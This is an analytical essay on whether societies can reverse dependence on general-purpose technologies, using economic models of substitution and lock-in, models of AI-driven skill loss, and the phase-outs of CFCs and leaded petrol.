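# Can a society reverse its dependence on a general-purpose technology? Evidence from CFCs, leaded petrol, fossil energy, computing and AI

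## What dependence on a technology is, and what reversing it would mean

Refrigerators once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that turned out to destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments banned CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and manufacturers switched to other gases that kept refrigerators working. Leaded petrol was also phased out while cars continued to run on petrol. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee trace the history of leaded petrol from its first wide sale in the United States in 1925 to the phase-outs that began in the 1970s. Withdrawing electricity, by contrast, would stop every refrigerator, whichever gas it used, as well as the factories that make the gas.

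CFCs and leaded petrol are narrow products. Such substances or devices have few uses, and a government can remove them while the functions they served continue. Electricity, by contrast, is what economists call a general-purpose technology. Scholars have written a great deal about how such technologies arise and spread, but much less about how any technology ends. Koretsky and Stegmaier (2023), in *Technologies in Decline*, attribute this to an "innovation bias" in the history, economics and sociology of technology.

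### General-purpose technologies

The term "general-purpose technology" entered economics with Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth?'*, which gives such a technology three defining features. Most sectors of the economy use it, it keeps improving long after its introduction, and firms in other sectors build their own inventions on it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) has nearly the same definition, and its examples range from the steam engine and the factory system to semiconductors and the Internet.

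Electricity has all three marks. It helped make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the Internet possible. Computing acquired the marks gradually. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, judge that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious date for the change. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the two technologies in the American economy and found that electrification spread more broadly, while information technology looked more "revolutionary". AI is clearly improving and spawning new products, but its breadth is harder to judge, because a bank whose staff draft letters with a chatbot counts as a user even if they could go back to drafting them by hand next week.

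The three marks leave out a characteristic that matters in that last case, the absence of close substitutes. Of the six characteristics that Bekar and his co-authors use, it bears most on reversal. They argue that in many of its applications a general-purpose technology is both unique, since no other combination of technologies could produce the application, and "Leontief", after a production function in which inputs combine in fixed proportions. If one input is missing, output falls to zero, however much there is of the rest. A computer, for example, produces nothing without electricity. The economic historian Alexander Field had offered the felt-tipped pen as a "general-purpose" innovation of no great consequence, but Bekar and his co-authors reply that it fails their test because people can write with so many other things. AI passes this test in some applications and fails it in others.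 A clerk can write the bank's letter, but no staff of clerks could answer millions of people at once, at any hour, for next to nothing.

Field and other historians also doubt that these technologies form a distinct class. Bekar and his co-authors reply that technologies lie on a continuum from the very specific to the very general, and that economists may still find it useful to study one end of it. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle which technologies count as general-purpose. Some scholars recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution, while Bekar's group prefers a longer list that includes the printing press, the railways and the three-masted sailing ship. The choice of list affects any claim that no society has ever reversed its dependence on such a technology, because two or three cases are too few to generalise from, and the longer list includes the three-masted ship,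 which world trade no longer relies on.

Fossil energy fits the definition only loosely. It is a family of fuels (coal, oil and gas) behind several general-purpose technologies, including the steam engine, the internal combustion engine and much of the electricity supply. These fuels are about as widely used as those technologies but easier to substitute. A lamp works equally well on power from a coal plant or a dam, while a computer has no substitute for electricity. Evidence about leaving fossil fuels therefore concerns replacing the energy sources behind general-purpose technologies, and it applies only partly to giving up electricity or computing.

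### Dependence and lock-in

Dependence on a technology is the loss that a user or a society would suffer, over a stated period, on having to do without it. Write V(T) for the value of what people produce and enjoy over a period T with the technology in place, and V₀(T) for the most they could manage over the same period without it. Dependence is then the difference:

D(T) = V(T) − V₀(T)

A claim that a society depends on a technology has to specify how long the society would go without it. Most households can manage an hour without electricity. Over a month without it, water pumps stop and hospitals run out of fuel for their generators. Over thirty years, people would rebuild much of the economy around gas lamps, steam and water power. They would still be far poorer, but the loss would be smaller in the thirtieth year than in the first. Someone who calls a society "totally dependent" on a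 technology and someone who says it would adapt may therefore both be right, if they mean different periods.

The loss from giving up a technology also depends on how many users give it up. A single firm that gives up computers loses customers to rivals that kept them. If every firm gives them up together, that competitive loss disappears, but each firm's suppliers, banks and carriers must also work without computers. Adding up the losses that users would suffer individually can therefore overstate or understate the loss to a whole society. Frequent use is also a poor measure of dependence. An office may use many felt-tipped pens and lose almost nothing if they become unavailable.

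Lock-in, which is easy to confuse with dependence, occurs when past adoption makes a technology hard to leave even if a better one exists. A standard example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails (retold in Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). Britain settled its "gauge war" by an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the spread of one. Once most lines share a gauge, a railway that adopts a different one cannot exchange wagons with its neighbours, even if its own track would carry more. Each adopter makes the common gauge more attractive to the next, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. This is a form of path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental events narrow later choices.

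*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) applies the idea to energy and argues that industrial economies locked themselves into fossil fuels as technologies and institutions evolved together. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues add behavioural norms to the causes, and consider energy especially prone to lock-in because its equipment costs so much and lasts so long.

The distinction affects the cost of ending dependence. If only lock-in prevents a switch to a better alternative, society pays once for the changeover and gains afterwards. If the alternative is worse, the loss recurs every year that society does without the original technology. Most real cases mix the two, and much of the dispute over fossil energy is about how much each contributes.

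### Four events that people call reversal

The word "reversal" covers several different events, and evidence that one of them is possible can easily pass for evidence about another.

*Exchange of a supplier or component.* A company that moves its customer-service chatbot from one developer's language model to another's no longer depends on the first developer, but it relies on language models as much as before.

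In *replacement*, something else takes over the technology's function. For example, a city can sell its diesel buses and carry passengers on the same routes in battery-powered ones.

A society can withdraw a technology from one field of use and keep it in another. Farmers in most countries gave up the insecticide DDT, but some health authorities still spray it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

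*Renunciation* means that users stop using a technology and accept the loss of some or all of its function. When British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, no other supersonic airliner replaced it, and passengers went back to slower flights.

Which of these labels fits depends on how the technology is defined. Removing CFCs from refrigerators was a replacement if the technology is CFCs, but only a change of component if it is refrigeration. Similarly, a country that swaps coal plants for wind farms replaces a fossil fuel but changes only how it generates electricity. Concorde's retirement is ambiguous in the same way, because passengers lost the speed but could still fly across the Atlantic. A claim that some technology "has been reversed before" can be checked only if it specifies both the technology and its function.

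Replacement raises a further difficulty for general-purpose technologies because it can end dependence on a particular technology without ending dependence on its function. If engineers found something that did everything electricity does, society could give up electricity but would depend just as heavily on its successor. Whether that counts as success depends on the original complaint. Replacement fully solves the problem with fossil fuels if the problem is carbon dioxide. But if the complaint about a technology is that people can no longer manage without that kind of help, only withdrawal from some fields or renunciation would address it.

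Koretsky and Stegmaier describe a similar range, from abandoning a single artefact or substance to discontinuing an entire system, and they also leave open whether ending a technology must involve a substitute. They warn against treating decline as innovation in reverse. Those who push a technology out face owners, workers and communities with something to lose, and have to deal with what remains, such as nuclear waste that lasts long after the power station is gone.

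### Four quantities

How large the loss is, and how long it lasts, depends on four things that one can at least try to measure.

Breadth of use is the number and variety of activities that rely on the technology. If a product has only a few uses, a regulator can list them and find an alternative for each. Electricity has too many uses to list, and they depend on one another. For example, the factory that would build the replacement equipment also runs on electricity.

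The performance gap is the difference in cost or quality between the technology and the best available alternative for a given use. The same technology may have almost no gap in one use and an enormous gap in another. Candles are a tolerable substitute for electricity in lighting a dinner table but not in running a telephone exchange. Averaging the gap over all uses therefore hides the uses that would delay a withdrawal.

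How quickly a society can reverse its dependence on a technology depends on the lifetime of its capital stock, meaning the equipment, buildings and networks in service. An owner who switches to a different kind of boiler when the old one wears out pays only the difference in price between the two kinds, but one who scraps a boiler halfway through its life also loses its remaining years of service. The problem is worse for large installations. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, looked for four warning signs of inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital intensity and reliance on specialised infrastructure (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

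Skill atrophy is the decline of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. It increases dependence by lowering V₀. An accounts office that bought its first computers last year could return to paper ledgers within days. In an office that bought them forty years ago, nobody has ever kept a paper ledger, so dependence has grown even if the computers are no better than they were. Bekar and his co-authors define technology as knowledge that people embody in machines, in their own training and in the way they organise work. On that definition, the second office has lost an older technology, even if the ledgers are still in the cupboard. The definition also limits what reversal can mean, because a government can end the use of a technology far more easily than it can erase the knowledge of how to make it.

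The four factors matter over different timescales. Over decades, owners replace most equipment anyway and people can relearn old skills if somebody is left to teach them, so the remaining dependence comes from the performance gap, summed over all the uses. Over a few weeks, the equipment and skills at hand determine almost all of the dependence.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Societies often fail to decide early about a technology, even when it will grow harder to leave as people build on it. *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why. While a technology is young, society could change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) reconstructs it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people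 could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble in 1908, but they could not have foreseen the smog, the lead in the petrol or the drain on oil reserves. The car was very hard to change by the time these harms were easy to list, decades later.

The hardening has a technical cause and a political one. Technologies come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling liken it to lock-in. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasizes the political cause, which is that constituencies gather around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. The two causes call for different remedies, because money or votes can win over a constituency but can't remove a technical dependence such as a computer's need for electricity.

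Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and recommended "corrigible" technologies, in which people can find mistakes quickly and correct them at little cost. Croy objects that this brings back the problem it was meant to avoid, because corrigibility costs money and a developer who cannot foresee the harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy's solution is that foresight is a matter of degree, since the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This seems right, but it only makes the dilemma less severe.

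The law review article goes further and argues that experience has refuted the extreme form of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. Industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control, though usually late. Most of these successes involve harm that spreads by a known physical route, such as through a pollutant that inspectors can measure. Control is harder for general capabilities whose effects depend on what people do with them, because regulators must intervene in millions of separate uses rather than in the technology itself. It is harder still when one name covers a loose collection of methods, as with AI, one of the article's examples. A ban on something so poorly defined may prohibit harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

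The question now arises for AI because firms and public bodies are building it into their work while its harms are still in dispute. This puts AI somewhere between Collingridge's car of 1908 and the car of his own time. Some researchers, including Kulveit and colleagues in a 2025 paper that Jedlička criticises, also argue that growing reliance on AI could erode human control over institutions in a way that is effectively irreversible.

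## Economic models of what it costs to remove a technology

Nobody can observe what a society would produce without a technology it still uses, so economists estimate the loss from what people pay for the technology now. The simplest estimate uses a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It implies that, for a small cut in the supply of an input, the percentage fall in total output equals the input's share of all production costs multiplied by the percentage cut. For example, if electricity makes up 5% of costs and its supply falls by 1%, output falls by 0.05%.

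Nothing else matters, including which industries use the electricity and whether they have an alternative. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that this is because, under perfect competition, every user places the same value on a little more or less of a good. Each firm buys electricity until one more unit is worth no more than its price. The price therefore measures what a firm would lose with its last unit, whether it smelts aluminium or sells shoes.

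But the price measures only the value of that last unit. A firm that loses 1% of its electricity can turn off the sign outside, while a firm that loses half has to stop a production line. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large shocks and compares electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each had sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so the original theorem predicts the same damage from an equal shock to either. But shoppers who lost Walmart could go to another shop, while most users of electricity can't easily replace it.

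Their correction depends on how an input's share of spending changes as the input becomes scarce. If users can't easily do without it, its price rises by more than its quantity falls and its share of spending grows, so each further cut costs more than the one before. This happened to oil in the 1970s. World oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, and Baqaee estimates that a shock of a given size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Allowing for this change, Baqaee and Farhi put the cost of the decade's oil shocks at 0.61% of world output, against 0.23% from Hulten's theorem alone.

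### A worked example

The elasticity of substitution, s, says how easily users can replace one input with others. If s is 0.5, a 1% rise in the relative price of electricity leads firms to cut their use of it by 0.5% relative to other inputs. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, turns this number into a loss of output:

Y = [(1 − a) + a·E^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is output and E is the remaining amount of the input, both as fractions of today's level, and a is the input's cost share today. The supply of everything else stays the same. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = E^a.

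If the supply of an input with a 5% cost share is halved, Hulten's rule gives an output loss of 2.5%. The formula gives 3.4% if s is 1, 4.8% if s is 0.5 and 13% if s is 0.2. In the last case the input's share of spending rises from 5% to 46%, a more extreme version of what happened to oil. The table extends the calculation of output losses to deeper cuts and to a much smaller input. Its figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real technology.

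| Elasticity (s) | Halved, 0.1% share | Halved, 5% share | Cut by 90%, 0.1% share | Cut by 90%, 5% share | Removed, 0.1% share | Removed, 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 2.7% | 0.11% | 5.2% | 0.13% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 0.07% | 3.4% | 0.23% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.37% | 13% | 45% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Breadth of use, roughly measured by cost share, and ease of substitution affect the loss separately. With good substitutes (s = 5), removing the input with the 5% share reduces output by only 6.2%, though that is about fifty times the loss from removing the input with the 0.1% share. With poor substitutes, even a tiny input can be critical, so removing a narrowly used product causes little loss only if something else can replace it. A 90% cut in the small input at s = 0.2 reduces output by 45%, more than eight times the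 loss from the same cut in the large input at s = 5.

The 100% losses are doubtful. If s is 1 or less, the formula predicts zero output when the input disappears, however small its share, yet people produced a lot before they had electricity. The formula applies one elasticity to every use, from the easiest to replace to the hardest. Economists estimate elasticities from modest changes in price and supply, so the estimates are weak evidence about the last tenth of a technology's use. The formula is therefore least reliable for complete removal, the case that matters most here.

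### What changes with time

Elasticities are usually low at first and rise later. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies finding that elasticities between production inputs are well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, over a business cycle. A bakery with a gas oven needs gas until it replaces the oven, and by then suppliers may have better electric models. In the table, a 90% cut in an input with a 5% share reduces output by 79% at s = 0.2 and by 11% at s = 1. The same ban could therefore be catastrophic if imposed overnight but serious and bearable with long notice. Forecasts of what Germany would lose without Russian gas in 2022 depended largely on assumptions about how fast users could adapt.

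Economies are also more flexible when workers can change industries. In Baqaee and Farhi's simplest model, an economy with an elasticity of 0.2 responds as if it were 0.2 when nobody can move, but responds to a moderate shock as if it were about 0.56 when everyone can move freely. The improvement comes from workers moving into the industry whose product has become scarce, which is possible in a shortage but forbidden under a ban. Workers must then move into making substitutes instead, which helps little until a substitute has been developed.

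The loss can also grow over time. Baqaee describes joint work with Hannes Malmberg on an American trade war, in which consumption falls by 0.6% if the capital stock stays fixed but by up to 2.6% once it adjusts. Tariffs make imported equipment more expensive, so firms invest less and the capital stock gradually shrinks. Withdrawing a technology that factories need to make machinery could have the same slow effect.

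### Why a small cost share can hide a large dependence

A technology can become cheaper and take a smaller share of spending while people come to rely on it more. If the supply of the input with the 5% share is doubled instead of cut, with s at 0.5, its share of spending falls to 2.6%. The economy now has more output to lose, but someone who looked only at spending would think it half as exposed as before. Computing has become cheaper in this way for decades.

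Inventions that build on a general-purpose technology widen the gap between its cost share and what a society would lose by giving it up. Today's cost share is therefore a poor guide to that loss when many other technologies depend on the one being removed. A payment-card network, for example, spends little on electricity compared with the value of the purchases it handles, but it can't handle any of them without electricity. Such an invention may also remove a fallback, because a bank that moves its customers to cards and apps closes branches and lets its cashiers go. This lowers the elasticity of substitution, even if the price of electricity stays the same.

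Hulten's theorem also assumes that markets are perfectly competitive and that production adjusts smoothly, but real supply chains meet neither condition. Baqaee reports a study of Belgian manufacturers in which losing 1% of suppliers raised costs per unit by about 0.3% of total variable costs. Under perfect competition the effect would have been zero, because another supplier would have offered the same thing at the same price. Removing a technology puts many suppliers out of business at once, so estimates that assume perfect competition probably leave out part of the damage. The formula also measures only lost output, so it omits benefits such as the prevention of skin cancer by a ban on CFCs.

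### Increasing returns and lock-in

The models so far take the technology's advantages as given. But some of those advantages may exist only because so many people already use it, as with a common railway gauge. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models how two new technologies with increasing returns to adoption compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each chooses whichever offers more when they arrive and keeps it.

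In a simple example, people who prefer technology A get 10 units of value from it and 8 from B, people who prefer B get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.8 units to its value. At first everyone chooses the technology they prefer. But if chance gives A a lead of three adopters, they add 2.4 units to its advantage, which outweighs the 2 units that a newcomer who prefers B would lose by choosing A. That newcomer and everyone afterwards then does better with A. On average, one technology reaches this lead after nine adopters, and each is equally likely to win. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict a monopoly but not which technology would have it.

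The winning technology may also be the worse one. Suppose that everyone has the same tastes, that A is worth 10 units plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and that B is worth 8 plus 2 for each. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else. After twenty people have adopted A, it is worth 30 units to the next person and B is worth 8, but B would be worth 48 if those twenty had chosen it instead.

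A subsidy of 5 units for choosing B would have no effect at this point. The government would have to pay the next adopter 22 units, the one after that 20, and so on, for a total of 132 across eleven people. After that, B would match A without a subsidy and soon pull ahead. Small payments therefore fail, but a large enough one can reverse the whole market, which is why *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

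Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his typewriter's bars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines and typists learned to use them, so the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Arthur also suggested that petrol cars beat steam cars because they gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898, and that steam might have been the better choice if it had been developed equally. He did not think all technologies behave this way. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, and he expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market for similar reasons.

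The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such stories suggest. They thought the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is faster was weak. They also pointed out that the owner of a much better alternative can profit by offering early users a discount or a guarantee, then recovering the cost once the market has switched. Arthur deliberately left this out of his model, in which nobody owns either technology or looks ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis thought lock-in was a concern only when people could have known of a better option and switched at an acceptable cost, but did not. They found few convincing examples.

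If entrepreneurs can profit by moving users to a better technology, most technologies that survive for a long time do so because they are better than the alternatives, and removing one would cause a lasting loss. This argument is persuasive for keyboards, because a bad layout harms the people who use it. It is weaker for CFCs and fossil fuels, because much of the harm falls on people who neither buy nor sell them. An entrepreneur can't charge the rest of the world for a thicker ozone layer, so private profit gives too little reason to switch.

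### Two models of dependence on AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who use AI in their work. A user can check the system's answers, work through the reasoning independently, or accept whatever comes back. Hila treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off. Suppose that two colleagues each gain 3 units if both check their AI-written reports and 1 unit if neither does. If only one checks, the careless colleague gains 5 for producing more, and the careful one falls behind and gains nothing. Each is better off not checking, whatever the other does. (The numbers are only an illustration, since the model specifies the ranking of the payoffs and not their size.)

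Hila then changes Arthur's formula for the value of adopting a technology:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

P is the quality of the work, C is the effort it takes, n is the number of adopters and r is the gain from working the same way as everyone else. In Arthur's version, a technology improves as more people use it, but here quality falls once enough people delegate without checking, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. The last term still grows, so joining can remain worthwhile for each person while the quality of everyone's work declines. Hila calls this sociotechnical lock-in.

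The paper doesn't estimate any of these quantities, although the outcome depends on their sizes. If quality falls quickly, for example, users will notice and start checking again. Hila accepts that the system could settle into a different state, with either a lasting minority of careful users or institutions that enforce audits and disclosure. The remedies therefore change how people use AI without ending its use. Hila explains how careless delegation could persist but doesn't estimate what a society would lose without AI.

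Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, address that loss more directly by modelling the decline of human skill. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the fraction of tasks that they delegate to AI. K is the AI's capability, where 1 means that it matches a fully skilled person. Two equations link them:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

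In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε lets a person with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (at rate γ) and when others delegate (at rate δ).

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left, depending on where they start. At K = 1 the first outcome stops being stable. The paper's headline threshold is lower, at about 0.85, and comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps in which random variation tips some of them into dependence early. Average skill in that simulation is 0.59 when K is 0.85 and 0.16 when K is 0.90.

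These results come from the model, not from measurements of people. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate in each of four fields, from exam performance to piloting, to match a single measured loss of skill, so the model was bound to fit. They also fitted the skill equation to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries. It fitted them well, but the technology in that test was the internet, and gradually changing scores cannot show whether there is a threshold. They acknowledge that the evidence concerns the rates of decline, not the collapse, and call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

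To apply the threshold to real systems, the paper assumes that K can be measured by dividing an AI's scores on four tests, including the bar exam and a medical licensing exam, by an expert's. On that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so society crossed the threshold more than three years ago. But passing the bar exam doesn't show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, and the researchers treat these values as upper bounds. They also argue that calculators are safe because each replaces only one narrow skill, but neither equation has a term for the number of skills replaced.

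The claim that lost skill hardly ever returns matters most for reversal, but the paper's recovery times are inconsistent. In one passage, people with no skill need about 2,000 units of time to regain half of it after losing all access to AI. In another, recovery takes between 28 and 78 units. Solving the first equation with the paper's values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92. If people forget at the same rate of 0.05, which is within the range the researchers tested, full delegation also takes about 92 units to reduce their skill from 1 to 0.01, so recovery is slow but no slower than the loss. People in the model stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating while the AI is available, and withdrawing it would end that delegation.

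In the model, requiring people to do some tasks without AI beforehand also limits the loss. At K = 0.90, requiring this for a fifth of tasks raises average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still have less than a third of full skill. Requiring unaided work on two-fifths of tasks raises average skill to 0.528.

In this model, unlike one in which skills simply fade, skill drops suddenly once AI improves past some level, and people who have lost most of their skill recover far more slowly after the AI is withdrawn than people who have kept some. Testing for either difference would mean following the same workers for years, including a long period without the AI.

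## Case histories of two narrow products: CFCs and leaded petrol

Governments have withdrawn CFCs and leaded petrol, so there is a record of how users responded, whereas economic models can only estimate the cost of a withdrawal in advance. Economists have also checked some of the forecast costs against real prices. Both withdrawals took decades. In the United States, use of both had fallen far before anyone set a date for a complete ban.

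### CFCs

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are stable, do not burn and are barely toxic. The stability turned out to be the problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

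The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

In the year of that paper, American companies made 376 million kilograms of the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and 56% of it went into aerosol sprays. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) of its CFC rules, consumers and manufacturers began turning away from CFC aerosols before the government acted. Shoppers who had heard about the theory on the news bought other products, and companies began to advertise pump sprays and cans with hydrocarbon propellants. EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978. By 1980, American use of CFCs in aerosols had dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier level.

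Other uses kept growing. Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the non-communist developed world peaked at 813 million kilograms in 1974, then fell, but had climbed back to 703 million by 1986. Electronics firms were also buying more of a third compound, CFC-113, to clean their products.

The table gives each industry's share of American CFC use in 1985 and the main ways it later gave up CFCs. The shares combine EPA's breakdown for each of the three compounds with the amounts companies produced. They are approximate because EPA could not trace a significant part of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 to any use.

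| Use | Share, 1985 | Main ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 32% | New refrigerants; recovery of old CFCs during repairs |
| Foam for insulation and cushions | 31% | Other gases to blow the foam |
| Solvents | 25% | Less waste; water-based cleaning; soldering that needs no cleaning |
| Miscellaneous, including hospital sterilisation | 8% | Less waste; other sterilising gases |
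| Aerosols | 4% | Hydrocarbon propellants; pumps |

The refrigerant in household refrigerators, the most familiar use, accounted for less than 2% of total use. Car air conditioners used far more because they leaked and needed refilling. EPA's engineers divided the market for CFCs and halons (related chemicals for fighting fires) into 74 applications, which was a lot of work for a regulator but few enough to review one by one.

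In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling rapidly each spring, which no atmospheric model had predicted. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze CFC use at its 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level in 1993 and 50% in 1998. Developing countries with low use could wait up to ten years longer. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a country could not profit by staying out and supplying members.

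Halving CFC use could not have solved the problem. EPA calculated that emissions of CFC-11 or CFC-12 would have to fall by about 85% just to stop their concentration in the air from rising. But the Protocol required members to review the limits regularly as evidence came in, and they soon replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Under the American timetable, set out in Ben Lieberman's critical study *The High Cost of Cool*, companies could make a quarter of their 1986 output in 1994 and 1995, and none from 1 January 1996. Lieberman, writing before the deadline, objected that the timetable stayed the same even though NASA had admitted an error in its prediction a few months after the President agreed to the faster schedule. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007) confirms that production and import of CFCs ended on that date across the developed world, except for inhalers and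 a few other exempted uses. Developing countries followed by 2010.

The small number of producers made all this easier to enforce. A single trade association could collect output figures from every maker of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the non-communist developed world. Governments could therefore limit what a few chemical companies made and let rising prices reduce use, without inspecting every workshop that used a CFC. Some producers also stood to gain from regulation. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) mentions a suggestion that DuPont accepted regulation because it held patents on promising substitutes and hoped to increase its market share.

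Users could cut back before those substitutes were available. A garage could capture the refrigerant from a car's air conditioner and put it back after the repair, instead of letting it escape as mechanics had previously done. Factories and hospitals could also lose less of the CFCs they bought. EPA estimated that prompt action by five industries would reduce the cost of regulation up to 2000 from $2.9 billion to $1.1 billion, even if every other industry responded slowly. The five were car air-conditioner servicing, car air-conditioner manufacturing, solvents, hospitals and aerosols.

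Conservation also gave chemical companies more time to introduce new chemicals. EPA expected a two-year delay in those chemicals to make the 1993 cut difficult if industries were slow to conserve CFCs, but to matter little if they were quick, because conserving CFCs usually cost less than buying the new chemicals. The elasticity of substitution in this market therefore depended on how quickly garages and factories conserved CFCs, as well as on chemists' work on replacements.

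The ban stopped companies from making and importing CFCs, but people could keep the machines that contained them. The EPA assumed that a household refrigerator lost only about 1.5% of its refrigerant a year and lasted about 17 years, so most owners could run theirs without a refill until it wore out. Cars and large cooling systems needed refills more often. Repairers used CFCs left over from before the deadline or recovered from scrapped equipment, and they could convert many car air conditioners to a newer refrigerant.

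### Leaded petrol

An engine "knocks" when petrol ignites too early under pressure, which wastes power and can damage the engine. Octane measures a fuel's resistance to knocking. American refiners began adding tetraethyl lead in the 1920s because it raised octane cheaply, and higher octane allowed carmakers to build more powerful engines. Lead also left a deposit that protected the valve seats, the surfaces that the valves close against.

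Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol could also raise octane. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute the choice of lead to its low price and to ignorance of its dangers. The price is a good explanation, but the dangers were partly known. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes lead poisoning as one of the most frequently observed occupational diseases, with a record going back to Roman times. In 1924 tetraethyl lead killed several workers at the plants that made it. Nobody had yet measured how breathing small amounts from exhaust fumes for years affected children.

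The decline of leaded petrol in the United States began with efforts to reduce smog. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 model year to cut smog-forming emissions, and lead ruins the catalyst. EPA therefore required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel and carmakers to fit a filler opening that accepted only the unleaded nozzle. Demand for leaded petrol then fell as old cars were scrapped. This turnover and limits on refiners' use of lead had cut the amount of lead in petrol by about 80% by the early 1980s.

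Those limits nearly ended in 1981, when the Reagan administration reviewed them. Most people expected it to relax them, but EPA tightened them in October 1982. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, finds it most surprising that many refiners, after opposing regulation since the 1920s, came out against the White House's plans. According to Newell and Rogers, one reason was that several large refiners had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol with less lead, and weaker rules would have helped the small competitors that had not. The makers of lead additives had no such reason to change sides. They and their allies tried to undo the limits in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group that supported the phase-out.

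In 1985 EPA decided to reduce the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50 that July and 0.10 in January 1986. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues did the analysis behind the decision in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985). They used a computer model of American refineries that finds the cheapest way to produce a given set of fuels. They ran it with the old and new limits and took the difference in refining costs as the cost of the rule. They estimated this cost at $608 million for 1986, falling to $441 million by 1992 because demand for leaded petrol was declining anyway.

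The rule's benefits for 1986 came to $7.8 billion. Three-quarters of that was from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, but EPA did not rely on that part because the research was so new. The remaining $1.9 billion was still about three times the cost, and included $600 million saved on children's medical care and extra schooling. The team expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below the blood lead level at which doctors recommended follow-up tests and possible treatment.

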